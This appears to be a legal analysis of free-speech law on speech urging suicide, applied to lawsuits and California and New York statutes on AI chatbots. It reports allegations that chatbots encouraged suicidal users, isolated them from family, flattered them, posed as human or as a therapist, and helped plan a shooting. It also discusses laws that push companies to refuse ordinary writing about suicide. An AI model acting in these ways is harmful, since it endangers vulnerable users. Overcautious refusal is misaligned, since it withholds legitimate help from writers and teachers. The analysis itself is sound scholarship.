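The law looks different when someone speaks privately to a person they know is suicidal. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota man, searched suicide forums for people in despair and wrote to them posing as a caring young nurse who was suicidal herself. He urged a 32-year-old man in England and a 19-year-old woman in Canada to end their lives and falsely promised to die too. Both later died by suicide, the man a few days after telling Melchert-Dinkel that he still hoped things might change.

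Minnesota made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide. A trial judge convicted William Melchert-Dinkel of advising and encouraging suicide. In *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (Anderson, 2014), the state's supreme court reversed the convictions, holding that a state may punish someone for assisting a suicide but not for advising or encouraging one.

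The state had argued that his messages belonged to an unprotected category. The court considered three.

- Incitement didn't apply because suicide, which Minnesota stopped treating as a crime in 1911, is not lawless action.
- Speech that forms an integral part of a crime is also unprotected, but again suicide was not a crime. The state replied that the crime was the breach of this very statute. The court called that circular, since any ban on speech would be valid if speech became unprotected as soon as a legislature banned it.
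- Fraud failed because lying alone doesn't remove protection, and Melchert-Dinkel had gained no money or other material advantage from his lies.

The remaining question was whether the statute survived strict scrutiny. Nobody doubted that preserving life is a compelling interest, so the court asked whether the bans on assisting, advising and encouraging suicide were each narrow enough. It read "assist" to mean giving a particular person what they need for suicide, which can include words alone if they explain a method. That ban was narrow enough because the link between the help and the death is direct and general public discussion stays free. The bans on advising and encouraging were too broad because they could cover someone who merely supports another person's decision, and support for suicide is a viewpoint on a matter of public concern. Under such a law, a daughter who told her dying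 father that she respected his wish to end his life might be committing a crime.

The example of the daughter is a good reason to reject a broad ban, but not to protect Melchert-Dinkel's messages. The court used a dictionary definition of "encourage", to give courage, confidence or hope, which made the ban look very broad. It read "assist" more carefully. It could have read "encourage" just as carefully, as deliberate pressure on a person known to be in crisis, and then asked whether that narrower ban was constitutional. One justice agreed with the majority about advice and encouragement but dissented on assistance, which he thought required a concrete act, since otherwise the law might cover books. The majority answered that the statute applied only to speech aimed at an individual.

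In *FEN v. State* (Smith, 2016), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld a jury's verdict that Final Exit Network, a right-to-die organization, had assisted a suicide. The court ruled that the state's ban on assisting suicide survived strict scrutiny, both in general and as applied to the group.

Massachusetts reached a harsher result in the case of Michelle Carter, who was 17 when her 18-year-old boyfriend died by suicide in 2014. The two rarely met and kept up their relationship by text and phone. He had survived several earlier attempts. At first Carter urged him to get treatment, but in the last weeks she helped him plan, played down his worries about his family and scolded him for delaying. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (Kafker, 2019).

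The timing of Carter's words decided the case. The trial judge found that her conduct over the preceding twelve days was reckless but had not caused the death. But during the attempt her boyfriend became frightened and stopped, as he had done before. The judge found that Carter told him by phone to go back, and then neither called for help nor told him to stop. No recording of the call exists, and the main evidence is a message she sent to a friend two months later. The court concluded that her instruction had overpowered his will and so legally caused his death. A finding of legal causation doesn't rule out other contributing causes, and Kafker acknowledged that causation is a complex question in any suicide.

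Carter argued that the state was punishing her for words. The court answered that manslaughter law forbids recklessly causing a death by any means and doesn't mention speech. It held that her words were integral to a crime, like a blackmailer's, and therefore unprotected. It added that the conviction would survive even strict scrutiny, because the restriction covered only pressure that overcomes a vulnerable person's will to live. The court said that its ruling did not reach discussions of euthanasia in general, or between a terminally ill adult and a doctor, relative or friend. Punishing those discussions would raise serious First Amendment concerns.

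These two decisions are hard to reconcile. Minnesota's court refused to treat words as part of a crime when they were the whole crime, and Carter's instruction was also just words. Massachusetts's best answer is that manslaughter existed long before this case and usually involves no speech, whereas Minnesota had written a law about advice and encouragement. This helps show that Massachusetts wasn't targeting an opinion, but it doesn't show where pressure ends and persuasion begins, because a general law can punish protected speech too. Carter raised this objection in her appeal, which the US Supreme Court declined to hear in January 2020, according to SCOTUSblog's *Carter v. Massachusetts*.

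Calvert argues in *The First Amendment and Speech Urging Suicide* that courts should apply the *Brandenburg* test before they treat speech urging suicide as unprotected. Setting aside the test's requirement that the urged act be unlawful, Carter might well have lost under it, since she told one person to act at once and he was likely to obey. The test would give more protection to speakers whose influence is less direct, such as a friend who wrote something cruel weeks before a death.

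### Instructions meant to be used

In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland, one of them a child. He had followed a manual on contract killing published by Paladin. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. For the purposes of its free-speech defense, Paladin conceded that it had intended the book to help criminals commit murder, and that the book had helped the killer.

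In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Luttig (1997) held for a federal appeals court that the First Amendment did not bar the suit against Paladin. People may argue in the abstract that murder is justified, but someone who gives a criminal detailed instructions in order to help takes part in the crime. Courts had already upheld convictions of people who explained at meetings how to file false tax returns, and one had held that the First Amendment gave no defense to a man suspected of selling instructions for making illegal drugs. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Supreme Court refused to hear Paladin's appeal.

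Luttig's decision relied chiefly on the law of aiding and abetting, in which the crime need not be imminent. Someone who supplies plans for a bank robbery is an accomplice even if the robbers wait a year. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* instead presents the decision as an application of *Brandenburg*, with the book "preparing" readers for imminent lawless action.

He did see a danger for innocent publishers, since a chemistry textbook could help a poisoner and its author might foresee that. He therefore suggested that when a work reaches a large, mixed audience, the First Amendment may require proof that the speaker meant to help, not just knew that somebody might misuse the information. Paladin had conceded its purpose, so the court didn't have to decide how a family could prove such a purpose.

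*Rice* doesn't apply directly to suicide because suicide, unlike murder, isn't a crime. Yet Luttig listed successfully soliciting a suicide among the offenses that people commit through speech and that government must be able to punish. The Minnesota Supreme Court later protected some of that speech.

### The same facts when a chatbot is speaking

Five facts about the speech do most of the work in these decisions.

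| Case | Intended the harm? | Spoke to one known person? | Knew of the danger to that person? | Gave instructions? | Was the harm imminent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *McCollum* | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Herceg* | No | No | No | Described a practice, with warnings | No |
| *Watters* | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Melchert-Dinkel* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least once | Court didn't decide |
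| *Carter* | Reckless | Yes | Yes | Yes, to resume an attempt | Yes |
| *Rice* | Yes, by its own concession | No | Knew that criminals would use the book | Yes | Not required |

*Intent* is the hardest to apply. If a chatbot wrote to a suicidal user exactly what Melchert-Dinkel wrote to his victims, a court would probably look for the company's intent, because US law has not settled whether a chatbot can intend anything. Paladin conceded that it wanted to help murderers, but OpenAI's rulebook forbids its models to encourage or enable self-harm. If liability requires a purpose, families will almost always lose, however bad the reply was.

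Recklessness would be easier to prove. It was enough in *Carter*, and the Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that it is enough to punish threats. A company might be reckless if it knew from its own tests that a model encouraged suicide in long conversations and released it without reasonably trying to fix the problem. But unlike Carter, who took a risk with one person whose fears she knew, the company would have taken a risk with millions of strangers. Prosecutors may soon test whether this difference matters. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation into the company, which Rinkerman (2026) describes in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*. The cases Rinkerman covers involve alleged help with violence against others as well as suicide.

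A chatbot is much closer to Carter than to Osbourne on *address to one person*. The Osbourne fan's family could allege only that he felt personally addressed. A chatbot answers the user's last message, perhaps by name, and changes its reply if the user hesitates. Its company can't argue, as a record label can about a song, that everyone received the same thing.

However, speech doesn't lose protection just because it is addressed to a particular person. Minnesota's court protected encouragement aimed at individuals, and in *Chiles* the Supreme Court called for strict scrutiny of a law about what a counselor says to her own clients. Private conversation is also where people most need to speak freely about wanting to die. But publishers are protected partly because they can't adapt a song or a book to the one person it might hurt, and that reason doesn't apply to speech addressed to an individual.

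The clearest difference between a chatbot and a board game is *knowledge of the listener's state*. The maker of Dungeons & Dragons couldn't have known which players were fragile, but a chatbot's user may have said so in the conversation. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes lawsuits in which families allege that users told ChatGPT about their suicidal intentions. But telling a chatbot something doesn't by itself mean that any person knows it. Carter understood what her boyfriend told her, whereas perhaps nobody at OpenAI ever sees what a user confides in ChatGPT.

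A classifier's flag comes closer to knowledge, but because so few users are in danger, most flags may be wrong. If one of OpenAI's trained reviewers reads the conversation and shares the concern, the company knows as much as a human listener would. A rule that based liability on knowledge alone would therefore put companies that look for users in danger at greater legal risk than companies that don't. Courts could avoid this by asking what a company should have known, but that is a negligence standard, which Rubin rejected for publishers because he thought it would lead them to avoid risky subjects. A chatbot company under the same pressure would probably avoid them too, and would stop answering the mother who asks what to lock away.

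The line between *instruction and advocacy* is the easiest to apply because a court can usually tell them apart by reading the text. Instructions received the least protection in both *Melchert-Dinkel* and *Rice*, and Scanlon's distinction between means and reasons supports that result. A state therefore has its strongest case when it stops a chatbot from giving a method to someone who wants to die. Minnesota's court assured the dissenting justice that books describing suicide stay lawful because they address the public. By that reasoning, a chatbot that repeated a passage from such a book to one user might be assisting suicide, even though a library offering the book would not be. Treating them differently is defensible if the user has disclosed suicidal thoughts, but much less so if the user is a historian.

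Encouragement gets more protection than instructions, although it may be just as dangerous. The Minnesota court protected it as a viewpoint. But when a chatbot tells a despairing user that nothing will improve, probably no one is expressing a view on public policy, because the company disowns the statement and the user didn't ask for a debate. Listeners still have a right to hear the case for assisted dying, which a law against "encouraging" suicide could block. A law that only banned pressuring a user who has disclosed a present crisis would still let voters hear that case. The speech it restricted would also be closer to what Massachusetts punished than to the viewpoint Minnesota protected.

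Whether harm is *imminent* depends on the conversation. A chatbot may be replying to a user who has just said that they intend to die that night, which is as immediate as Carter's telephone call and more immediate than anything in *Hess*. Far more often, the conversation continues for weeks and no single reply seems decisive. In *Carter*, twelve days of reckless messages did not count as a cause of death, and the conviction rested on the final call. A court that followed that approach might focus on a chatbot's last few replies and disregard months in which it had increasingly agreed that the user had nobody else.

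## Have courts accepted free speech as a defence in chatbot suicide cases?

The first American court to consider the defense left it unresolved. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let a mother sue the makers of Character.AI over her son's death, but did not decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. The case settled before the judge returned to that question. Families and state governments have since brought many more suits. Their lawyers usually argue that the product was badly designed, because that claim is easier to defend against a free speech objection than one about the chatbot's words.

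### Megan Garcia's suit

Garcia's son began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. The app let users talk to "Characters", chatbots that imitated celebrities, fictional people or professionals. Garcia alleged that her son talked mainly with Characters from *Game of Thrones*, that some of these conversations were romantic or sexual, and that he became dependent on the app within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room, left his basketball team and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but didn't know about the app. The suit never reached a trial, so no court decided whether Character.AI had contributed to his death.

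Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its two founders and Google, with claims including product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Her complaint concerned both what the Characters wrote, including their remarks about suicide, and the app itself. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over, and it did not check its users' ages. Characters imitated a person typing, wrote hesitations such as "uhm" and often insisted that they were real people. One that her son used presented itself as a licensed therapist.

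In January 2025 Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the whole suit. Its lawyer wrote, "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims", as quoted by Courthouse News. The company relied on the decisions that had protected Ozzy Osbourne's songs and Dungeons & Dragons, and compared Characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games. Its main argument was that its users had a right to receive what the Characters wrote.

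According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia answered that a speaker must intend to convey something, and that language models have no intentions in the human sense. The company replied that this requirement belongs to the *Spence* test for expressive conduct and doesn't apply to "pure speech", such as the Characters' words.

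### "Not prepared to hold"

In her order of May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway first let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights. People in court normally can't assert other people's rights, but judges often make an exception for a seller whose customers would lose access to something. Conway cited a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men, who had to be 21 to buy weak beer that women could buy at 18. Character Technologies was likewise defending its customers' access to its product.

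She then asked whether there was any speech for those customers to receive. The company, she wrote, had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". It had compared chatbots to video games without showing how they are alike. The Supreme Court protects games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and Conway wanted the company to explain how a chatbot does something similar. She agreed with the company that the test of intention applies to cases about conduct, but held that speech in words must also be expressive. Drawing on Justice Barrett's doubts about moderation by AI, she thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of a system to which people had handed the choice of what to say. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage".

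A judge who declines to hold that chatbot output is speech leaves the question open. When a defendant moves to dismiss, the judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks whether the suit would fail anyway. If it might succeed, the parties gather evidence, and the defendant can raise the free speech defense again before trial. One trial judge's order on such a motion also doesn't bind any other court.

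Much of the coverage missed that the court had not yet decided the free speech question. Courthouse News reported that Conway had said the company's language models are not speech. The text of a note by the law firm Akin, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), contradicts its headline by correctly explaining that the court declined to decide at this stage. The Associated Press was more careful, with Payne's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025) reporting that the judge had rejected the free speech argument "at least for now".

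Conway's other rulings may prove just as important. She treated Character.AI as a product, which allowed Garcia to sue over a design defect (a flaw that makes a product's design unreasonably dangerous). She also found that the company could owe the boy a duty of care. The company did not have custody of him, so the exception discussed by the court in the Dungeons & Dragons case did not apply. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to the public that they can control.

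Conway also let the claims against Google continue, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google supplied part of the technology and knew of the danger. Google told the Associated Press that it did not create, design or manage the app. Conway dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

### Was the judge right to wait?

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman replies that stringing words together is the very definition of speech. He argues that a judge could ask who was speaking, but not whether there was any speech. He partly blames the strategy of Character Technologies, which relied on its users' right to listen. The company thereby avoided saying who had written the Characters' lines, but gave up what he considers some of its best arguments. He is also uncomfortable celebrating a listener's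 right when the listener was allegedly addicted and came to harm.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and compares AI output with expression that people create using any other tool. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (June 2025) urged her to permit an immediate appeal. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss must usually wait until the case ends to appeal, and FIRE feared that the order might go unreviewed for years. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology made a related objection in a joint brief, arguing that people make expressive choices when they train and use a model. In AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), Clay Calvert wrote that the ruling "misses the mark" and called it unfortunate that chatbot output might not count as speech.

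The Colorado clinic whose brief compared free speech with copyright also argued that the question depends on facts. According to Grigic, the clinic told the court that it would be premature to dismiss the case before anyone had gathered evidence. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, lists among its "takeaways" from the order that the First Amendment does not apply and that the output is not protected speech, though Conway held neither.

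The clinic's argument is a good reason to wait if the company claims that its own choices are expressive, because a court would need to know what those choices were. It is a weaker reason if the company relies on its users' rights. Conway accepted that users may have a right to receive output, but then used Barrett's question of whether a company has expressed anything. If the right belongs to the reader, it isn't obvious why the reader should lose it because no human chose the words. A judge could hold that people only have a right to receive speech and that text without a speaker isn't speech, but Conway gave no argument for that view.

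Waiting also has drawbacks. Gathering evidence is expensive, and a company that can't find out early whether its product has constitutional protection may settle, or may make its chatbot avoid difficult subjects, as Croskey feared musicians would. But the company holds most of the evidence, so an early dismissal could leave a family unable to learn what it knew.

According to a court filing of January 7, 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle *Garcia*; they also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreement as one "in principle". The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle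 lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, so other judges are free to follow or ignore it.

### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son died by suicide that spring. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case, *Raine*, as the first of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated their son from the people who loved him when he wrote about his mental health. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

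Both statements could be true, because a chatbot can recommend help in one reply and discourage it in another. OpenAI's figure supports an argument about care and causation rather than free speech. It could also help the Raines, because if ChatGPT recommended help that often, it had repeatedly responded to signs of danger, and a jury might ask whether anything followed besides more referrals.

California has grouped *Raine* with similar suits in a proceeding called JCCP 5431. Seven plaintiffs or families requested this in November 2025, in a petition covering eight cases. Lawyers gave notice of four more before Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, so his order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists twelve. Not all of them involve suicide, or even a death, and three of the seven petitioners are suing over harm to themselves.

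OpenAI supported grouping the cases, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy's order paused all twelve cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a single judge took charge, which delayed any ruling on free speech. But grouping the cases could make such a ruling more important, because one state appeals court will review them all, and its published decisions bind trial judges throughout California.

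According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the suits all allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported in late 2026 that the families were learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

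The federal ruling in *Lyons v. OpenAI* let a chatbot suicide case proceed without deciding a free speech defence. The case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a suit in state court focuses on the mother's death and the federal suit on the son's. OpenAI argued that the two overlapped too much for both to go ahead. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in a five-page ruling on April 13, 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He denied OpenAI's motion because the state case might not resolve the federal one. The plaintiff's law firm, Hagens Berman, accurately lists the result as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but this is easy to misread as a rejection of a free speech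 defence.

Free speech came up in litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October 2026 a widow who says ChatGPT helped plan the attack told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI.

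A victory for her might do little to help families suing over a suicide. A court could rule for her by following *Rice*, the decision about the contract killer's manual, without deciding whether chatbot output is generally speech. *Rice* concerned help with a crime, so its reasoning might not extend to suicide cases.

### When a state sues

On January 8, 2026, the day after the settlement filing in *Garcia*, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, alleging that it preyed on children and led them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that this was the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, also names the company's founders.

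Florida has focused on OpenAI. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that his office would subpoena the company over the university shooting, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The state later sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Uthmeier has said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", and a private complaint in Tallahassee, *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), opens with the remark.

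When an attorney general sues instead of a family, an elected official has chosen the target. That official may be enforcing an ordinary consumer law in good faith, but another could use the same power to sue a company over its chatbot's political slant. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, urging them to strengthen their safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". That request is explicitly about what chatbots write, which makes it harder for a state to argue later that it objects only to their design.

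Kentucky may gain little even if it wins. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company. States can usually keep enforcing their consumer laws, but not collect any money they are awarded.

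### Section 230

Websites that host other people's posts have a second defense. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If one forum member encourages another to die, the family can sue the person who wrote the message but usually not the forum.

This defense applies poorly to a chatbot because no other person wrote the reply. Under the statute, anyone who helps create or develop information, even in part, is a provider of it. A company could argue that the words came from its training data or the user's prompts, or that a user invented the Character. But Garcia alleged that even custom Characters depend mainly on Character.AI's own programming and training, and Conway accepted this for the purposes of her order.

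The two defenses also conflict. A company using Section 230 has to argue that the words came from someone else, but to claim free speech rights of its own, it has to argue that the words reflect its choices. Relying on users' right to listen avoids this conflict, which Goldman thinks may be part of that argument's appeal.

Lawyers suing social media companies often challenge a platform's design rather than its posts, largely to get around Section 230. Those suing chatbot companies use the same strategy to get around the First Amendment. The strategy has had some success against social media companies. *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports a state judge's ruling that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred Minnesota's claims. However, a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its replies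 than TikTok's features are from its users' videos.

### Would harmless words have made a difference?

Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed only if they arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of possible defects included the missing age checks, the lack of any way to report a problem and the Characters' human mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of such defects, but that reasoning would turn almost any complaint about content into one about design. For example, it would treat a suit over a dangerous article as a suit over the printing press that made the article possible.

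A better test is to ask whether the plaintiff would still have a claim if the feature stayed the same but the words were harmless. If so, the suit is about design. Conway cited a Florida case that clearly passes this test, in which a person hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft on the theory that its app had distracted the driver. The driver would have looked away from the road whatever the screen displayed.

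Most claims over a suicide fail this test. If the app's Characters had taught Garcia's son chess for ten months, the missing age checks would not have exposed him to sexual messages or remarks about suicide. Goldman concludes that the line between an app's defects and its ideas is "illusory" because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does.

But the test is very strict, because a chatbot affects its users almost entirely through words. Courts could also ask what the company would have to change. A verdict against the company would threaten free speech much less if it could fix the problem and still let users discuss every subject and hear every opinion. Garcia's failure-to-warn claim does well by this standard. She alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. A warning to parents removes nothing from a conversation,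 although requiring one compels the company to speak.

Age checks also don't change what a chatbot says, but they can prevent some people from using it. Goldman argued that the First Amendment "categorically" prohibits government from requiring them, and that their absence therefore can't be a defect. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld Texas's age checks for pornography websites, although a chatbot also carries much speech that minors have a right to receive.

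The California petition alleges further defects in ChatGPT, including persistent memory, flattery, pressure to continue the conversation and constant availability. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a similar suit, in which a mother blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death.

The petition describes *memory* as a store of intimate details that helped make users dependent. A chatbot that remembered only a user's favorite recipes might raise a privacy problem, but it wouldn't give a family a claim over a death. Still, a shorter memory, or one that users could easily erase, wouldn't restrict the subjects a chatbot could discuss. But memory can also protect people. OpenAI's safety summaries carry signs of danger from one conversation to the next, so a jury that treated memory itself as a defect would discourage a useful safeguard. The families could argue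 instead that ChatGPT retained details that kept users talking but not signs that they were in danger. That would be a better claim, but it would again depend on the content of the conversations.

*Flattery* is the hardest to separate from words, since a chatbot flatters by writing agreeable things. The plaintiffs' best answer is that the defect comes from training. A model trained to produce whatever people like may praise a hopeless business plan as readily as it agrees with a user's despair, so the flaw is not limited to one subject, and OpenAI could correct it without banning any opinion.

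Yet EFF treats the same kind of training as a company's expression. If rewarding replies that accept climate science is an editorial choice, a court would have to explain why rewarding agreeable replies is only engineering. It might answer that a company that rewards agreement isn't trying to convey anything, because its chatbot will agree with users who hold opposite opinions. Even so, a court that found ChatGPT too agreeable would be telling OpenAI how to answer its users, and a judge would have to read the answers to know whether OpenAI had complied.

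*Session length* comes closest to passing the test. A teenager who talked about chess until four every morning would still lose sleep and might lose friends, so a claim for that harm doesn't depend on the content of the conversation. A claim over a death usually needs more than the number of hours. Length may also depend on content, since Moore and colleagues found that conversations lasted much longer after romantic messages.

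A rule requiring breaks would apply to every subject, and a court would probably use intermediate scrutiny but might still find that the rule went too far for adults. Goldman cites an Illinois decision, *Angelilli v. Activision*, which rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The court thought "addictive" just meant the games were engaging, and the same could be true of a novel that keeps someone up all night. Unlike a novel, though, ChatGPT can respond when someone tries to stop, and according to the petition it was built to keep the exchange going.

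*Failure to stop* can mean that a chatbot lacked a time limit, such as one that closes every conversation at midnight whatever the topic, or that it didn't end the conversation when the user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The second meaning depends on what the user said. Nobody would say the chatbot should have stopped if the user had been asking about castles, so this version of the claim fails the test.

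It also conflicts with the clinical advice against cutting off someone in crisis. If juries punished companies for continuing, companies could most easily avoid liability by ending the conversation at the first mention of suicide. Families would have a better claim if they argued that the company should have changed the chatbot's replies or alerted a person. However, changing the replies is plainly about content, and an alert takes away some of the user's privacy.

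The most direct way to stop a chatbot from talking to someone is a court order that closes the person's account. The Volokh Conspiracy discusses an attempt to get such an order against one ChatGPT user. Volokh thinks the order would raise a First Amendment problem because it would also block the user's lawful conversations. An award of damages doesn't itself close accounts, but it may lead a company to close them, and the users who lost access would have no First Amendment claim against the company.

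## Do laws on chatbots and self-harm survive free-speech scrutiny?

A law requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but a law barring them from discussing suicide at all probably would not. A California statute could be either kind, depending on how companies and courts read one phrase. States could regulate chatbots much more freely if courts decided that chatbot output isn't speech and that users have only a weak right to receive it.

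### What the statutes require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, according to The Decoder's *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", so a chatbot can qualify even if nobody markets it as a companion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, says that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots.

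Under SB 243, a company may offer a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol aimed at "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a crisis referral for users who express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and the company must publish the details on its website. These duties protect adults as well as children. From July 2027, companies must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they issued and what protocols they use. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

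New York has a similar law. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* says it requires companion chatbots to have protocols that detect and address expressions of self-harm and direct users to crisis services. It also describes a more drastic New York bill, S 5668, which would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours whenever a user appeared to express thoughts of self-harm.

In September 2026 California added SB 1119, called Adam's Law after the Raines' son. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps SB 243's protocol clause word for word and adds duties toward children, most of which apply from July 2027. Companies will need a protocol to reduce any material risk that a chatbot gives a child "a statement that promotes suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content." They must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves or discouraging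 them from telling a suitable adult about a safety concern.

Under California's statute, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if doing so could seriously endanger the child. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a company must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

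Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can rule out a bad reply from a language model, and almost any chatbot is therefore foreseeably capable of giving one. New York's legislature has since passed S 9051, which builds on AB 1064's language, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

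### What counts as "self-harm content"?

SB 243's wording could cover all passages about suicide, or only those that encourage or assist it. The Decoder read it broadly, reporting that companies would have to prevent conversations about suicide. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* likewise describes a duty to prevent content "related to" suicidal ideation or self-harm. The Assembly committee instead describes a duty to detect, remove and respond to suicidal thoughts that users express.

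The rest of the statute doesn't settle whether it bans every mention of suicide. Chatbots have to offer a suicide hotline, which suggests that the legislature didn't mean to go that far. But the annual report must describe protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, that would include a chatbot asking a user about suicidal thoughts, which trials have found to be safe.

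Suppose a novelist wants help with a chapter about a family in the year after a suicide, and a teacher wants a prevention lesson on warning signs, with a short scene in which a student confides in a friend. On the broad reading, the chatbot would have to refuse both requests because they ask for text about suicide. On the narrow reading, it would withhold only methods and encouragement, so it could give the teacher the whole lesson and the novelist everything the chapter needs.

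Companies have to interpret SB 243 before any court does, and the law gives them a reason to interpret it broadly. A user who comes to harm may be able to sue, but a novelist whose request is refused can't, because refusing too much doesn't violate the statute. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to block more.

That pressure has limits, because SB 243 requires a protocol, and a company with a serious one doesn't obviously break the law each time a bad reply gets through. Industry groups wanted to keep this kind of leeway when they opposed SB 300, a 2026 bill that would have replaced "reasonable measures" with a flat duty to prevent sexually explicit material for minors. CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) reproduces their argument that a single failure could then make a company liable regardless of its safeguards. The bill, which would have left the self-harm clause unchanged, passed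 the Senate 38–0, but the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on August 30.

### The protocol under strict scrutiny

The protocol clause is content-based because it applies only to text about self-harm. California could argue that it only requires a safety procedure, which each company can write for itself. But the state chose the subject, and a company can't legally offer its chatbot without restricting what it says on that subject. SB 243's exemption for video game characters is also content-based. It covers characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health or self-harm, so a game maker can avoid the whole statute by keeping its characters off certain subjects.

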